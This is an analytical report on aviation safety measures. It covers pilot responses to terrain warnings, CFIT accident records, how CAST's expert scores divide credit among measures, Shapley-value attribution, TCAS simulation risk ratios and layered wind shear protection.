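Honeywell's records suggest that pilots who respond to an alert usually do so quickly. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reported that the most common response time was two seconds. It was about the same for a caution as for a command to pull up, which surprised the Honeywell engineer who analysed the data. Pilots also responded to most kinds of alert at similar rates, though he had expected them to respond more often to the command.

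Honeywell used a crude measure, though, counting a response whenever the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees within ten seconds of the alert. Pilots also raise the nose to land, and two-thirds of the alerts for descending too fast came below 200 feet, so some of the counted responses may have been ordinary landings. The records also omit the date, time and weather. In daylight and clear air, airline procedures often allowed a pilot who could see the ground to continue, so a missing response was not necessarily a mistake.

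The record from accident investigations is much bleaker. In Khatwa and Roelen's sample of fatal accidents, 27 aircraft had GPWS. It gave a valid alert in 15 and none in nine, and in the other three nobody could establish whether it had sounded. Of the 12 crews whose reaction is known, eight did nothing and four tried to escape but did so badly, for example by turning or failing to level the wings. Two of those four also reacted late.

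The Civil Aviation Authority described how such a partial response can fail. One crew had 27 seconds of warning and added power, but turned instead of climbing. The alarm stopped as the aircraft crossed a valley, and it hit the ground soon afterwards. Another crew had 13 seconds. They stopped descending but flew level until a wing clipped a mountain top. The authority thought a climb would have saved the second aircraft and possibly the first.

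These samples leave out the crews who responded well and survived. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 crews heading for a crash receive a warning, and 950 climb to safety. An accident investigator would see only the other 50, and might conclude that crews never respond properly.

Samples that include incidents as well as accidents give a less extreme result. An IATA report on the years 2008 to 2017 examined 51 such events and found that pilots had not responded adequately to a TAWS warning in 47% of them. This is still not a failure rate for warnings in general, since a prompt recovery is less likely to be investigated than a crash. IATA's earlier report, *CFIT* (2016), counted 67 CFIT accidents from 2005 to 2014 and studied nine that had sufficiently detailed reports in English. Where the aircraft had a warning system, it worked as designed, though this could not always have prevented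 the accident. In some cases the system gave enough warning, but the crew reacted late or did not climb hard enough.

Business aviation is now trying to find out why pilots fail to respond to terrain warnings. In March 2026 NBAA launched a survey of pilots and updated its training scenarios. Richard Meikle, who leads its CFIT working group, said that response rates in industry data were "generally quite poor", by day or night, in clear air or cloud. He suggested that crews may think they have more time than they do, or may not believe the warning. NBAA also wants to know where alerts occur. Pilots had reported them, for example, on a long visual approach to an airport near Las Vegas.

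AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* notes that business aviation has not matched the airlines' reduction in CFIT accidents. The FAA's TAWS rule covers many business aircraft as well as airliners, so if TAWS alone explained the airlines' improvement, business aviation should have improved about as much. Better training and supervision at airlines could account for the difference. But business aircraft also use smaller airports, some of the aircraft are too small for the rule to apply, and many others don't have to have a terrain display.

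The terrain display may matter more than the response figures suggest. Honeywell found that neither pilot had selected it before 65% of the map-based alerts. The Volpe Center expected crews to see high ground on the display and turn away, which would prevent an alert. The 65% could therefore mean that the display works when pilots use it, or only that many pilots leave it off. Data on how often pilots select it on flights without alerts would show which explanation is right.

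### Accidents with working TAWS

For several years TAWS seemed to have a perfect record. In *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, Potter (2006) of the FAA told a joint government and industry safety group that no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had ever had a CFIT accident. Potter called the system a "stunning success" and added that the agency unofficially knew of no such accident anywhere in the world.

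Potter was writing only 14 months after the deadline for equipping existing aircraft. Before TAWS, large North American airlines had about 0.03 CFIT accidents per million flights on Boeing's figures, or about one every three years at ten million flights a year. Even if TAWS had no benefit, they would have had about a 70% chance of getting through those 14 months without a CFIT accident. The clean record is stronger evidence that TAWS helped regional operators, which had been losing 2.7 aircraft a year. However, those losses dated from 1988 to 1994, when many of their aircraft did not even have GPWS.

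Potter also put the safety benefit in the "high 90-percent range", but explained this as the share of airline passengers and crew who were flying with TAWS. That share measures how widely airlines had installed the system, not how many accidents it prevented.

The American record ended on 14 August 2013, when UPS Flight 1354 crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama. The Airbus A300 freighter was descending through cloud at night, on an approach without an electronic glide path. According to Bateman, the crew received alerts only just before impact. The aircraft lacked the latest recommended software, which would have alerted the crew slightly earlier, but he does not say whether that would have been early enough.

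Accidents had already happened abroad. Bateman lists three in which crews ignored the warnings:

| Aircraft | Accident | Warning before impact | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tupolev Tu-154 | Smolensk, Russia, April 2010 | 18 seconds | Continued descending in thick fog |
| Airbus A321 | Islamabad, Pakistan, July 2010 | More than a minute | Took no action |
| Sukhoi Superjet | Near Jakarta, Indonesia, May 2012 | 38 seconds | Assumed a database error and switched the system off |

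Bateman concludes that three of the four accidents, presumably these three, would not have happened if the crews had responded as trained. TAWS had given the warning time its designers intended. The Superjet crew's assumption was not absurd, because many alerts do come from database errors. Smolensk's airport was missing from the Tupolev's database, so the system could have sounded an alert there even on a normal approach.

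In other cases TAWS gave no alert. FlightGlobal describes a Mexicana Airbus A319 that clipped power lines 0.6 nautical miles from the runway at Zacatecas. Its older software stopped protecting the aircraft one nautical mile from the runway. A free upgrade, which the airline had not installed, extended the protection to a quarter of a mile from the runway and would have covered the place where the aircraft hit the wires. An analyst comparing accident rates would still count this aircraft as equipped with TAWS.

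### Training crews to trust the alarm

Since few pilots ever hear a genuine warning, they have to learn the response in a simulator. Flight Safety Foundation's *Terrain-avoidance (Pull-up) Maneuver* (2000) describes how an instructor inserts an "electronic mountain" ahead of the aircraft, steep enough that only a maximum climb will clear it. The crew repeats the exercise until they do it well. In a later session the warning comes without any briefing, so that the crew also practises deciding to believe it.

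Training can also make the problem worse. If the instructor simulates a mountain at an airport the crew know to be flat, they may dismiss the alarm as spurious and learn to do the same in flight. The foundation tells crews to keep climbing until the alarm has stopped and the radio altimeter confirms they are clear of the terrain. Waiting only for the alarm to stop would not have protected the crew whose alarm stopped over a valley.

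A terrain warning device and the training to respond to it can each do little without the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old GPWS sounds in time on 60 of every 100 flights heading for terrain, and that crews respond properly half the time. That saves 30 flights. Replacing the GPWS with a TAWS that sounds in time on 90 would save 45, a gain of 15. Keeping the GPWS but training crews to respond properly nine times out of ten would save 54, a gain of 24. Doing both would save 81, a gain of 51, which is 12 more than the two separate gains combined. Those 12 flights need both the earlier alarm and the better-trained crew. Because the CFIT training aid and TAWS arrived together, some of the flights saved since then probably needed both.

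## Expert scores that divide the credit among many measures

Experts can also divide the credit among measures that arrived together by judging how much each one helps. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary American group of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions, did this for hundreds of proposals. It formed in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines had killed 841 people in 30 months. A White House commission had just called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

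CAST's experts made their estimates to choose which measures to pay for, but people later used the estimates to say how much safer flying had become and why.

### From ten accidents to 106 proposals

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described CAST's method in AeroSafety World (2007). For CFIT, an analysis team used ten well-documented accident reports from several countries to write out the sequence of events in each accident, identify what went wrong at each step, and propose ways to prevent it. This produced 106 proposals, each with an estimated effectiveness. A second team then judged whether each proposal was technically possible, affordable, practical in daily operations, quick enough, free of lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public.

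There are 106 proposals for ten accidents, so their effects must overlap. If each proposal alone would have prevented just one of them, adding up the separate effects would give 106 prevented accidents.

The analysis team compared its results with earlier studies, including those of the Flight Safety Foundation and the Dutch laboratory. The US General Accounting Office (2000), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the team's causes and remedies were similar to theirs. This agreement supports the scores only modestly, because the earlier studies also inferred remedies largely from past accidents.

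### The scoring scale

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) applied a refined version of the method to approach and landing accidents. The analysis team made 192 proposals and rated 171 of them from 0 to 6 for effectiveness. A second team rated feasibility from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. A project became a high priority if it contained at least one proposal with a product of 5.1 or more.

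The table gives some of the scores relevant to terrain warning. The ratings are rounded, so multiplying them gives slightly different results from some of the products shown.

| Proposal | Effectiveness (0–6) | Feasibility (1–3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists that put critical items first | 5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Synthetic vision (a computer-drawn view of the ground ahead) | 5 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
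| TAWS in new and existing aircraft | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| Electronic glide path guidance for every runway | 4.2 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Immediate escape manoeuvre after a GPWS warning, unless the crew can see the terrain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| MSAW or similar radar warnings worldwide | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Fewer nuisance warnings from GPWS | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The experts gave both TAWS and better checklists a 5 for effectiveness, the highest score any proposal received. The tie probably reflects the accidents they had reviewed. Unlike TAWS, a checklist can stop a crew from landing with the wrong settings. The two scores might have differed if the sample had included more accidents in mountainous terrain.

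The scores for TAWS and the escape manoeuvre are hard to reconcile as shares of the credit. TAWS scored 5, but the manoeuvre it depends on scored only 1.7. The experts may have assumed that crews with TAWS would respond anyway, or that most airlines already taught the manoeuvre. Either assumption is reasonable when choosing what to add next, but the scores do not show that TAWS prevents three times as many accidents as the manoeuvre.

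The product is even less suitable for dividing credit, because it includes feasibility. The experts thought worldwide MSAW would be more effective than the escape procedure, but ranked it lower because it would be harder to introduce.

The cutoff was also partly a matter of judgement. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014), a later team working on loss of control says it chose 4.7 because it wanted a natural gap in the ranking, a reasonable balance between design, training and operations, and about the same proportion of successful proposals as earlier teams. These are sensible reasons when building a programme, but they make the final list a poor guide to which measures work best.

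### Turning scores into a percentage

CAST had a permanent measurement team estimate how much risk each project would remove. According to Matthews, the team scored the severity of every accident in CAST's data, estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident, and tracked whether airlines and the government were carrying out the projects.

In outline, suppose accident *j* has severity *s*ⱼ and a measure would prevent it with probability *p*ⱼ. If the measure has reached a share *q* of the fleet, it removes a share of the total risk equal to *q* × Σ*s*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σ*s*ⱼ.

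Weighting by severity can change the result greatly. Suppose one accident kills everyone aboard (severity 1) and another kills a tenth of those aboard (severity 0.1). A measure that prevented only the first accident would halve the number of accidents but remove 1 / 1.1, or 91%, of the risk. TAWS gets more credit under this weighting because CFIT accidents tend to kill most of the people aboard.

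Combining measures that would have prevented the same accidents is harder. One simple rule treats the measures as independent and multiplies the fractions of risk that each leaves. If one measure removes 50% of the risk and another removes 80%, together they leave 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and remove 90%. The 2001 report does not say whether CAST used this rule. It refers to the measurement team's method and presents the results as bar charts.

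The charts suggest that CAST allowed for overlap in some way. They show the share of American approach and landing accidents that the projects could eliminate if everyone carried them out in full. The scale stops at 25% for the approach and landing projects, 40% for the CFIT projects and 50% for all of them together. Chart scales usually stop just above the tallest bar. If the first two totals are above 20% and 30%, their sum is above 50%, the top of the combined chart's scale.

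These charts have a bar for EGPWS, so CAST did estimate a share for terrain warning, but it did not print the number. Even with a number, the bar would show a share of approach and landing accidents, not of the fall in CFIT.

Terrain warning's share of the credit would also cover more than the device itself. The Controlled Flight Into Terrain Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) gives a cost of about $328 million for large airlines, which includes maintenance, training and procedures for reacting to the alarm. CAST expected, in its plan for CFIT training (*SE012 DIP*), that the TAWS rule itself would require such training. CAST also listed training in escape manoeuvres as a separate measure, so some of the same training could count towards both.

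Even if TAWS deserves credit for preventing accidents, much of that benefit might have come without CAST. The FAA proposed its TAWS rule in August 1998, three months before CAST received its first CFIT analysis, and some airlines had begun fitting the equipment even earlier.

### The estimated 73% and the reported 83%

Two percentages are often quoted as CAST's results. The first is the measurement team's estimate, reported by Matthews, of a 73% total risk reduction by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. But the same article opens by stating that the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent", as if the figure came from counting accidents.

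The 73% figure had already appeared four years earlier in *Safer Skies Position Report* (Duke, 2003), a progress review in the airline pilots' union magazine. There it was the predicted reduction in the risk of death once 48 measures were complete. At the time, 23 were complete and 25 were under way. The 2007 estimate was based entirely on accidents from 1987 to 2000. It could change as airlines adopted more measures, but it could not show whether those measures were working.

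The 83% is a reported fall in the actual fatality rate. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements* attributes the entire fall, which it dates to 2007, to CAST's most promising measures. The page gives no baseline period and mentions no other cause.

The 83% fall in the fatality rate doesn't confirm the estimate that CAST's measures would remove 73% of the risk, because the fall includes the effects of everything else that changed. If CAST's measures removed 73% of the risk, 27% would remain, and other changes would have to remove 37% of that to bring it down to 17%. If other changes had instead halved the risk, CAST's measures would have needed to remove only 66% of the rest. The rate would also have fallen by 83% if CAST's measures had no effect and other changes removed 83% of the risk.

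Even a perfect match would not confirm the share given to any single measure. Suppose only a warning and a training course contribute, and the fractions of risk they leave are multiplied together. If the warning removes 70% of the risk and the training 10%, they leave 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, so the total reduction is 73%. The total is the same if the training removes 70% and the warning 10%. With 48 measures, far more combinations would give the same total.

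### What the early results suggest

The timing also makes it hard to give CAST all the credit. The programme's target used 1994–96 as its baseline, which falls within the run of accidents that led to CAST, so some regression to the mean was likely. Duke counts 16 fatal accidents in those three financial years, or 5.3 a year. At that rate there would have been eight from October 1997 to March 1999, but there were two, each with one death. According to the General Accounting Office, the programme's first measure, extra inspections of jet engines, began only in April 1999.

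Loss-of-control accidents also fell steeply, although CAST had barely addressed them. Duke counts ten in the three baseline years and lists four in the five and a half years from October 1997, a 78% fall in the annual rate. Duke also writes that "precious few" measures against loss of control were in place by 2003, apart from some training. The percentage is rough because there were so few accidents, but a large fall clearly did not require most of the measures that CAST was planning.

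The record for CFIT was even better. Duke found no fatal CFIT accidents among large US airlines in the previous five years. One would expect this if TAWS worked, but it is weak evidence for the same reason that Potter's clean record is.

The fatality rate also depends heavily on single crashes. Three loss-of-control accidents caused nearly all the deaths in the first five years of Duke's list, so the size of any measured fall depends on which years are compared.

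Duke gave much of the credit to CAST after considering several other explanations for the improvement, including better crew cooperation, stricter rules for commuter airlines, mandatory safety directors and the sharing of flight data. Some of these were also on CAST's list, which makes credit even harder to assign.

A measure could also be counted as complete before it had its full effect on safety. Duke's 23 finished measures include research into better cockpit alerts and a plan to install lights that show pilots the correct glide path, though the plan could not help pilots until the lights were installed. TAWS was also listed as complete, two years before the deadline for fitting it to existing aircraft.

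The General Accounting Office warned in 2000 that even if accidents fell, it might be hard to tell whether one measure, a group of measures or something outside the programme was responsible. Fatal accidents were too rare to judge a measure by, so the office suggested counting precursors, which are events such as unstable approaches that often come before an accident but usually end safely.

Of the five teams whose measures were being carried out, only the one working on engine failures had an adequate way to measure success. Its extra inspections were meant to find cracked engine disks before they broke apart in flight. The team could count both the cracks found, expected once in every 25,000 inspections, and the serious engine failures that still happened, which it hoped to cut by half. It is much easier to credit an inspection for finding a crack than to credit any one of 48 measures for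 a safe year. Even so, the General Accounting Office thought it might take two to five years to judge the result.

CAST may have been a good investment even though the credit is uncertain. Matthews put its cost at $540 million over 13 years, or about $42 million a year, and its expected savings at more than $670 million a year. The savings figure came from the same kind of estimates as the 73%, but even a tenth of those savings would exceed the cost. An airline deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on equipment or training needs more precise estimates.

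### When two measures prevent the same accident

Better data would not remove every disagreement about credit. Suppose that 100 accidents would happen without any new measures. Training alone would prevent 50, a warning system alone would prevent 80, and both together would prevent 90. Adding the separate figures for training and the warning system gives 130 prevented accidents, more than the 100 that would have happened without either.

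The reason is easier to see if the accidents are sorted by what would have prevented them:

| What would have prevented the accident | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Either measure | 40 |
| Only the warning | 40 |
| Only the training | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The warning can get credit for the first two groups, or 80 accidents, and the training for the first and third, or 50, so both get credit for the same 40 accidents.

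Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland, in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), explain that a case usually results from several causes acting together, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. Each case therefore counts in full toward each of its causes, and the shares can add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit. In the aviation example, the 40 accidents that happen only if both training and a warning are missing count toward both, so the lack of training is responsible for 50% of the accidents and the lack of a warning for 80%.

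Giving credit in order of introduction avoids counting an accident twice. If training comes first, it prevents 50 accidents and the warning prevents another 40. If the warning comes first, it prevents 80 and training prevents only 10 more. The total is 90 either way, but the warning's share doubles if it comes first. The proportions match the earlier example, in which GPWS accounted for either four-ninths or eight-ninths of the fall.

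The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise in 1953 for dividing the gains when several people cooperate. The Shapley value takes every order in which the members could join, records how much each adds on joining, and averages the results. Here the warning adds 80 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it receives 60. Training adds 50 or 10, so it receives 30. This is the same as giving each measure credit for the accidents that only it could prevent and splitting the shared 40 equally.

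### When one measure needs the other

Now suppose that untrained crews often ignore the warning or respond badly, so that the warning alone prevents only 20 accidents. Training alone still prevents 50, and the two together still prevent 90. The separate claims now add up to only 70, because at least 20 of the 90 prevented accidents needed both measures.

If training comes first, the warning adds 40 as before. If the warning comes first, it prevents 20 and training then adds 70. The Shapley value is now 30 for the warning and 60 for training, the reverse of the first example.

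One could instead start from the finished system and remove one measure at a time. Without the warning, 40 of the 90 prevented accidents would happen. Without the training, 70 would. These add up to 110, or 122% of the accidents prevented. In the first example, the same method credits the warning with 40 and training with only ten, a total of 50, because either measure alone would prevent many of the same accidents.

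The methods answer different questions:

| Method | Credit to warning and training, first example | Credit to warning and training, second example | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measure alone | 80 and 50 | 20 and 50 | What would it achieve if nothing else were introduced? |
| Training first | 40 and 50 | 40 and 50 | How much did each add, if training came first? |
| Warning first | 80 and 10 | 20 and 70 | How much did each add, if the warning came first? |
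| Removal from the finished system | 40 and 10 | 40 and 70 | How many accidents would return without it? |
| Shapley value | 60 and 30 | 30 and 60 | How can the total be divided without favouring either order? |

In both examples, adding the warning would prevent 40 accidents at an airline with trained crews. No one could tell from that airline's records whether the warning would prevent 80 accidents or 20 at an airline without the training. Someone advising the second airline would need the figure for the warning alone.

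Of these methods, only removal matches the counterfactual defined earlier. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, useful when the shares must add up to the total. It does not describe what would happen after any actual change. In the first example it credits the warning with preventing 60 accidents, but switching the warning off would not cause 60 more.

Applying the rule to CAST would also require far more information than the experts provided. They scored proposals one at a time, but calculating the Shapley value requires the effect of every combination. There are about 281 trillion combinations of 48 measures, so analysts would have to calculate nearly all the effects from an assumption about how measures interact, and the result would largely reflect that assumption.

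The Shapley value also depends on how the list is divided into measures. In the first example, suppose the training consists of two courses, either of which would achieve the full benefit by itself. If they count as separate measures, the warning's share drops from 60 to about 53, although the accidents are the same. CAST's list of completed measures has ten entries for CFIT, including TAWS and at least four others that involve pilot training. Combining those four into one could raise TAWS's share.

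## Simulation studies of collision avoidance and wind shear warning

Engineers can also simulate a safety measure's effects, which replaces some of the experts' judgement with calculation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a university research centre, has done this for two technologies aimed at other kinds of accident. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A group of sensors and radars warns them of wind shear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground. The laboratory helped develop both technologies, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

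### How TCAS advises pilots

TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and most replies include the other aircraft's altitude. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that the computer extends both flight paths in a straight line. If the paths lead to a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the computer gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, instructing the pilots to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. TCAS never advises a turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction precisely enough.

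The TCAS computer chooses between a climb and a descent by working out how much vertical separation each would give. It assumes the crew will respond after five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

A collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. The next year, Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS. The FAA's rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), gave airliners with more than 30 seats until 30 December 1991 to install it. Congress later allowed more time, and the final deadline was 30 December 1993, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009). Cargo aircraft were exempt until the FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003) set a deadline of the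 end of 2004 for the larger ones.

### Why collision counts are not enough

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet airliners now have about one midair collision per 650 million flight hours. The rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970. At today's 75 million flight hours a year, that is one collision about every nine years. The rate is a ten-year average, so it apparently rests on a single collision. With only one collision, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the published rate to more than five times the published rate.

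In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm reported one collision per 100 million hours, a figure that must also have rested on only three or four collisions. If the rate really has fallen further since then, most of that fall came after American airliners had TCAS. Researchers also can no longer compare airliners with and without TCAS, because nearly all of them carry it.

Air traffic control is the main confounder. Controllers normally keep airliners at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so most flights never need TCAS. Controllers also got better equipment. From the 1970s, transponders reported altitude to ground radars, so computers could warn controllers of conflicts, much as MSAW warned them of terrain. Katz and colleagues credit the long decline to air traffic control, training, procedures and collision avoidance technology together.

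### A risk ratio from simulated encounters

A simulation can isolate the effect of TCAS by running the same encounter with and without it. The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft pass close to one another. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used a model based on nine months of American radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They generated 500,000 simulated encounters from this model and calculated how often these led to a near midair collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their risk ratio compares the probability of a near midair collision with and without TCAS.

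| Encounter | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews follow its advice | 0.0161 | 0.0159 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS but one crew does not follow its advice | 0.0985 | 0.0961 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 0.1245 | 0.1229 |

The newer version of TCAS reduces the risk about 63-fold if both crews follow its advice and about tenfold if only one does. The remaining risk is therefore about six times as high when one crew does not follow the advice.

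The result also depends on the airspace. In simulations with a European encounter model, Kuchar and Drumm found a risk ratio of about 0.02 when both crews responded and 0.23 when one did not. Espindle and colleagues report that 60% to 75% of the aircraft in American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe. TCAS predicts an aircraft's path less accurately when the aircraft is climbing or descending.

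The two sets of figures give a rough idea of how much compliance matters. The table is based on the assumptions that both aircraft have TCAS, that each crew follows its advice with the same probability whatever the other crew does, and that TCAS has no effect if neither crew follows it.

| Crews that follow the advice | Risk ratio, American encounters | Risk ratio, European encounters |
|---|---|---|
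| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.37 |

If compliance drops from 100% to 75%, the remaining risk rises about sevenfold in American encounters. The software upgrade, by comparison, changed the risk ratios by less than 3%.

Real crews often don't respond to resolution advisories the way TCAS calculations assume. Lincoln Laboratory monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006 and recorded 1,725 advisories, one every 116 flight hours. When advised to climb, only 13% of crews did so as promptly and steeply as assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

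Those figures are probably too pessimistic for real emergencies. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of the crews who moved the wrong way could see the other aircraft and had decided that they did not need to climb. A crew that could not see it might well have followed the instruction. But most simulations apply the same pattern of responses to every encounter, regardless of its geometry or what the alarm does. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, warn that this can lead analysts to underestimate the risk of collision.

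### What the risk ratio leaves out

A risk ratio describes what happens once two aircraft are close, so it doesn't measure the effect of anything that keeps them apart. The risk per flight hour is the number of encounters per hour, multiplied by the chance that an encounter becomes a near collision without TCAS, multiplied by the risk ratio. In the American model, an aircraft had one encounter every 61 flight hours, and 0.30% of encounters would become near collisions without TCAS. In the European model, the figures were one every 432 hours and 0.28%.

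By these figures, an hour of flying in Europe without TCAS carried about the same risk as an hour in the United States with TCAS in encounters with unequipped aircraft (about six near collisions per million hours in each case). Europe's lower encounter rate therefore offered about as much protection as TCAS did in the United States. Espindle and colleagues attribute the higher American rate to denser traffic, especially small aircraft flying by sight. The difference shows how much the design and use of airspace can contribute to safety even without TCAS, though it does not measure the skill of European controllers.

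Air traffic control and TCAS can also give pilots conflicting instructions. On 1 July 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 over Überlingen, Germany, to descend because another aircraft was approaching. Their TCAS issued a command to climb, but they followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing 757 freighter, followed their own TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

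TCAS can reverse its advice when a situation gets worse, but it did not here. The unit on the Tupolev had priority, and it calculated that a climb would still keep the aircraft apart, although the crew were descending. Version 7.1 of TCAS checks whether the aircraft is following the advice. In simulations of encounters where one crew disobeys, this change increased vertical separation in 92% of the cases it affected. It prevented a near collision in 22% of them and caused one in 2%.

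### The collision near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet landing at Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet had a working TCAS, but TCAS gives no resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and the collision happened about 278 feet above sea level.

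The limit exists to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers designed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger advisories in aircraft that were landing. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would have allowed a lower limit, but nobody changed it.

The jet's crew received a traffic advisory, but FAA guidance prohibited them from manoeuvring in response to that alone, according to an NTSB (2026) presentation on its findings. The controller never told them about the helicopter, and the crew noticed it only about one second before impact. The helicopter had no TCAS. Its crew had tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch these on the low-level routes around Washington, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound.

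The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS that no airline had yet put into service. As currently designed, it would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. With a lower altitude limit, it would also have given the crew instructions for avoiding the helicopter, cutting the risk of collision by more than 90%. This figure applies to one set of circumstances and does not show how many extra alerts a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings, or whether those alerts would make pilots trust the system less.

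The accident was also unlike the encounters used to produce the TCAS risk ratios. Espindle and colleagues' model was based on encounters that TCAS would be expected to resolve, but at 278 feet TCAS could offer no resolution. We can therefore infer little from a risk ratio of 0.12 about aircraft that are about to land.

The NTSB listed the limits of the warning systems only as a contributing factor. It mainly blamed the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to the runway's approach path, failed to act on evidence of the danger, and relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. The causes also included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. In March 2025 the FAA removed the section of the route near the approach path from its charts, which protects landing aircraft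 without any change to TCAS.

### The layers of wind shear protection

The most dangerous wind shear comes from microbursts, strong downdrafts from thunderstorms that spread out when they reach the ground. An aircraft flying through one can lose much of its lift when a headwind suddenly becomes a tailwind, and it may be too low to recover. Delta Air Lines Flight 191 crashed in a microburst while approaching Dallas/Fort Worth in August 1985.

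Work on the problem had begun earlier. *Wind Shear Systems Implementation Plan, Benefit/Cost Study* counts eight American airline accidents from July 1973 onwards and describes FAA research into forecasts, ground sensors and cockpit equipment. Most of today's protection, however, arrived after 1985. Hallowell and Cho (2010), in *Wind-Shear System Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describe several layers:

- **Pilot training.** An FAA programme that started in 1987 teaches pilots to recognise signs such as blowing dust or shafts of rain, to stay away from them, and to climb out if they fly into wind shear anyway.
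- **Ground sensors.** Wind gauges on towers around an airport detect differences in wind between one place and another. The FAA had installed early versions before 1985 and later improved them.
- **Doppler radar.** These radars measure how fast rain and other particles are moving towards or away from them. In the 1990s the FAA installed dedicated weather radars at 46 airports and added wind shear processing to existing aircraft radars at 35 others.
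- **Airborne detection.** A 1990 rule required airliners to carry either a reactive system, which responds once the aircraft is in wind shear, or a predictive radar, which looks ahead. The FAA certified the first predictive radar in 1994.

Wind shear accidents became much rarer as ground detection systems, training and airborne radar were introduced. Cho, Hallowell and Weber (2008), in *Comparative analysis of Terminal Wind-Shear Detection Systems*, wrote that the near-zero accident rate "seems to confirm" the benefit of the ground systems, but it could equally seem to confirm the benefit of training or airborne radar. Hallowell and Cho acknowledged this difficulty in a later study, noting that reliable accident records begin only shortly before the first countermeasures.

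### How much each layer adds

Hallowell and Cho separate the layers by treating them as successive chances to avoid the hazard. If pilots recognise and avoid it by sight with probability *V*, an airborne system warns of it with probability *A*, and a ground system warns of it with probability *G*, the share of the original risk that remains is (1 − *V*) × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *G*).

Hallowell and Cho calculate *V* separately for each airport. In Boston, 75% of microbursts happen in daylight, and cloud and rain leave about 43% of those visible. They assume that pilots would recognise half of the microbursts they could see, which gives 0.75 × 0.43 × 0.5, or 16%. In Las Vegas, where the view is usually clearer, the result is 30%. The 50% is a flat estimate from a 1994 study, because nobody records how often pilots see a microburst without recognising it. If the true figure were 25%, training would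 prevent half as many accidents.

The effectiveness figures for predictive radar come from simulations and often exceed 95%. Hallowell and Cho reduce them for airports with many dry microbursts, which contain little rain for the radar to detect. They also allow for the fact that only about 63% of airliners carried the radar. For the ground systems, they model what each radar can detect around each airport, given the hills, the clutter and the strength of the signal a microburst returns.

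They then estimate the cost of wind shear accidents from 2010 to 2032. Training removes 26% of it, airborne systems remove 56% of what is left, and ground systems remove 84% of what is left after that. Together, the three layers remove 95%. The table shows how much each layer would remove from every 100 units of accident cost, depending on the order in which the layers are added. For simplicity, it uses the same average percentages in every order.

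| Layer | In the study's order | If introduced first | If introduced last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot training | 26 | 26 | 2 |
| Airborne systems | 41 | 56 | 7 |
| Ground systems | 27 | 84 | 27 |

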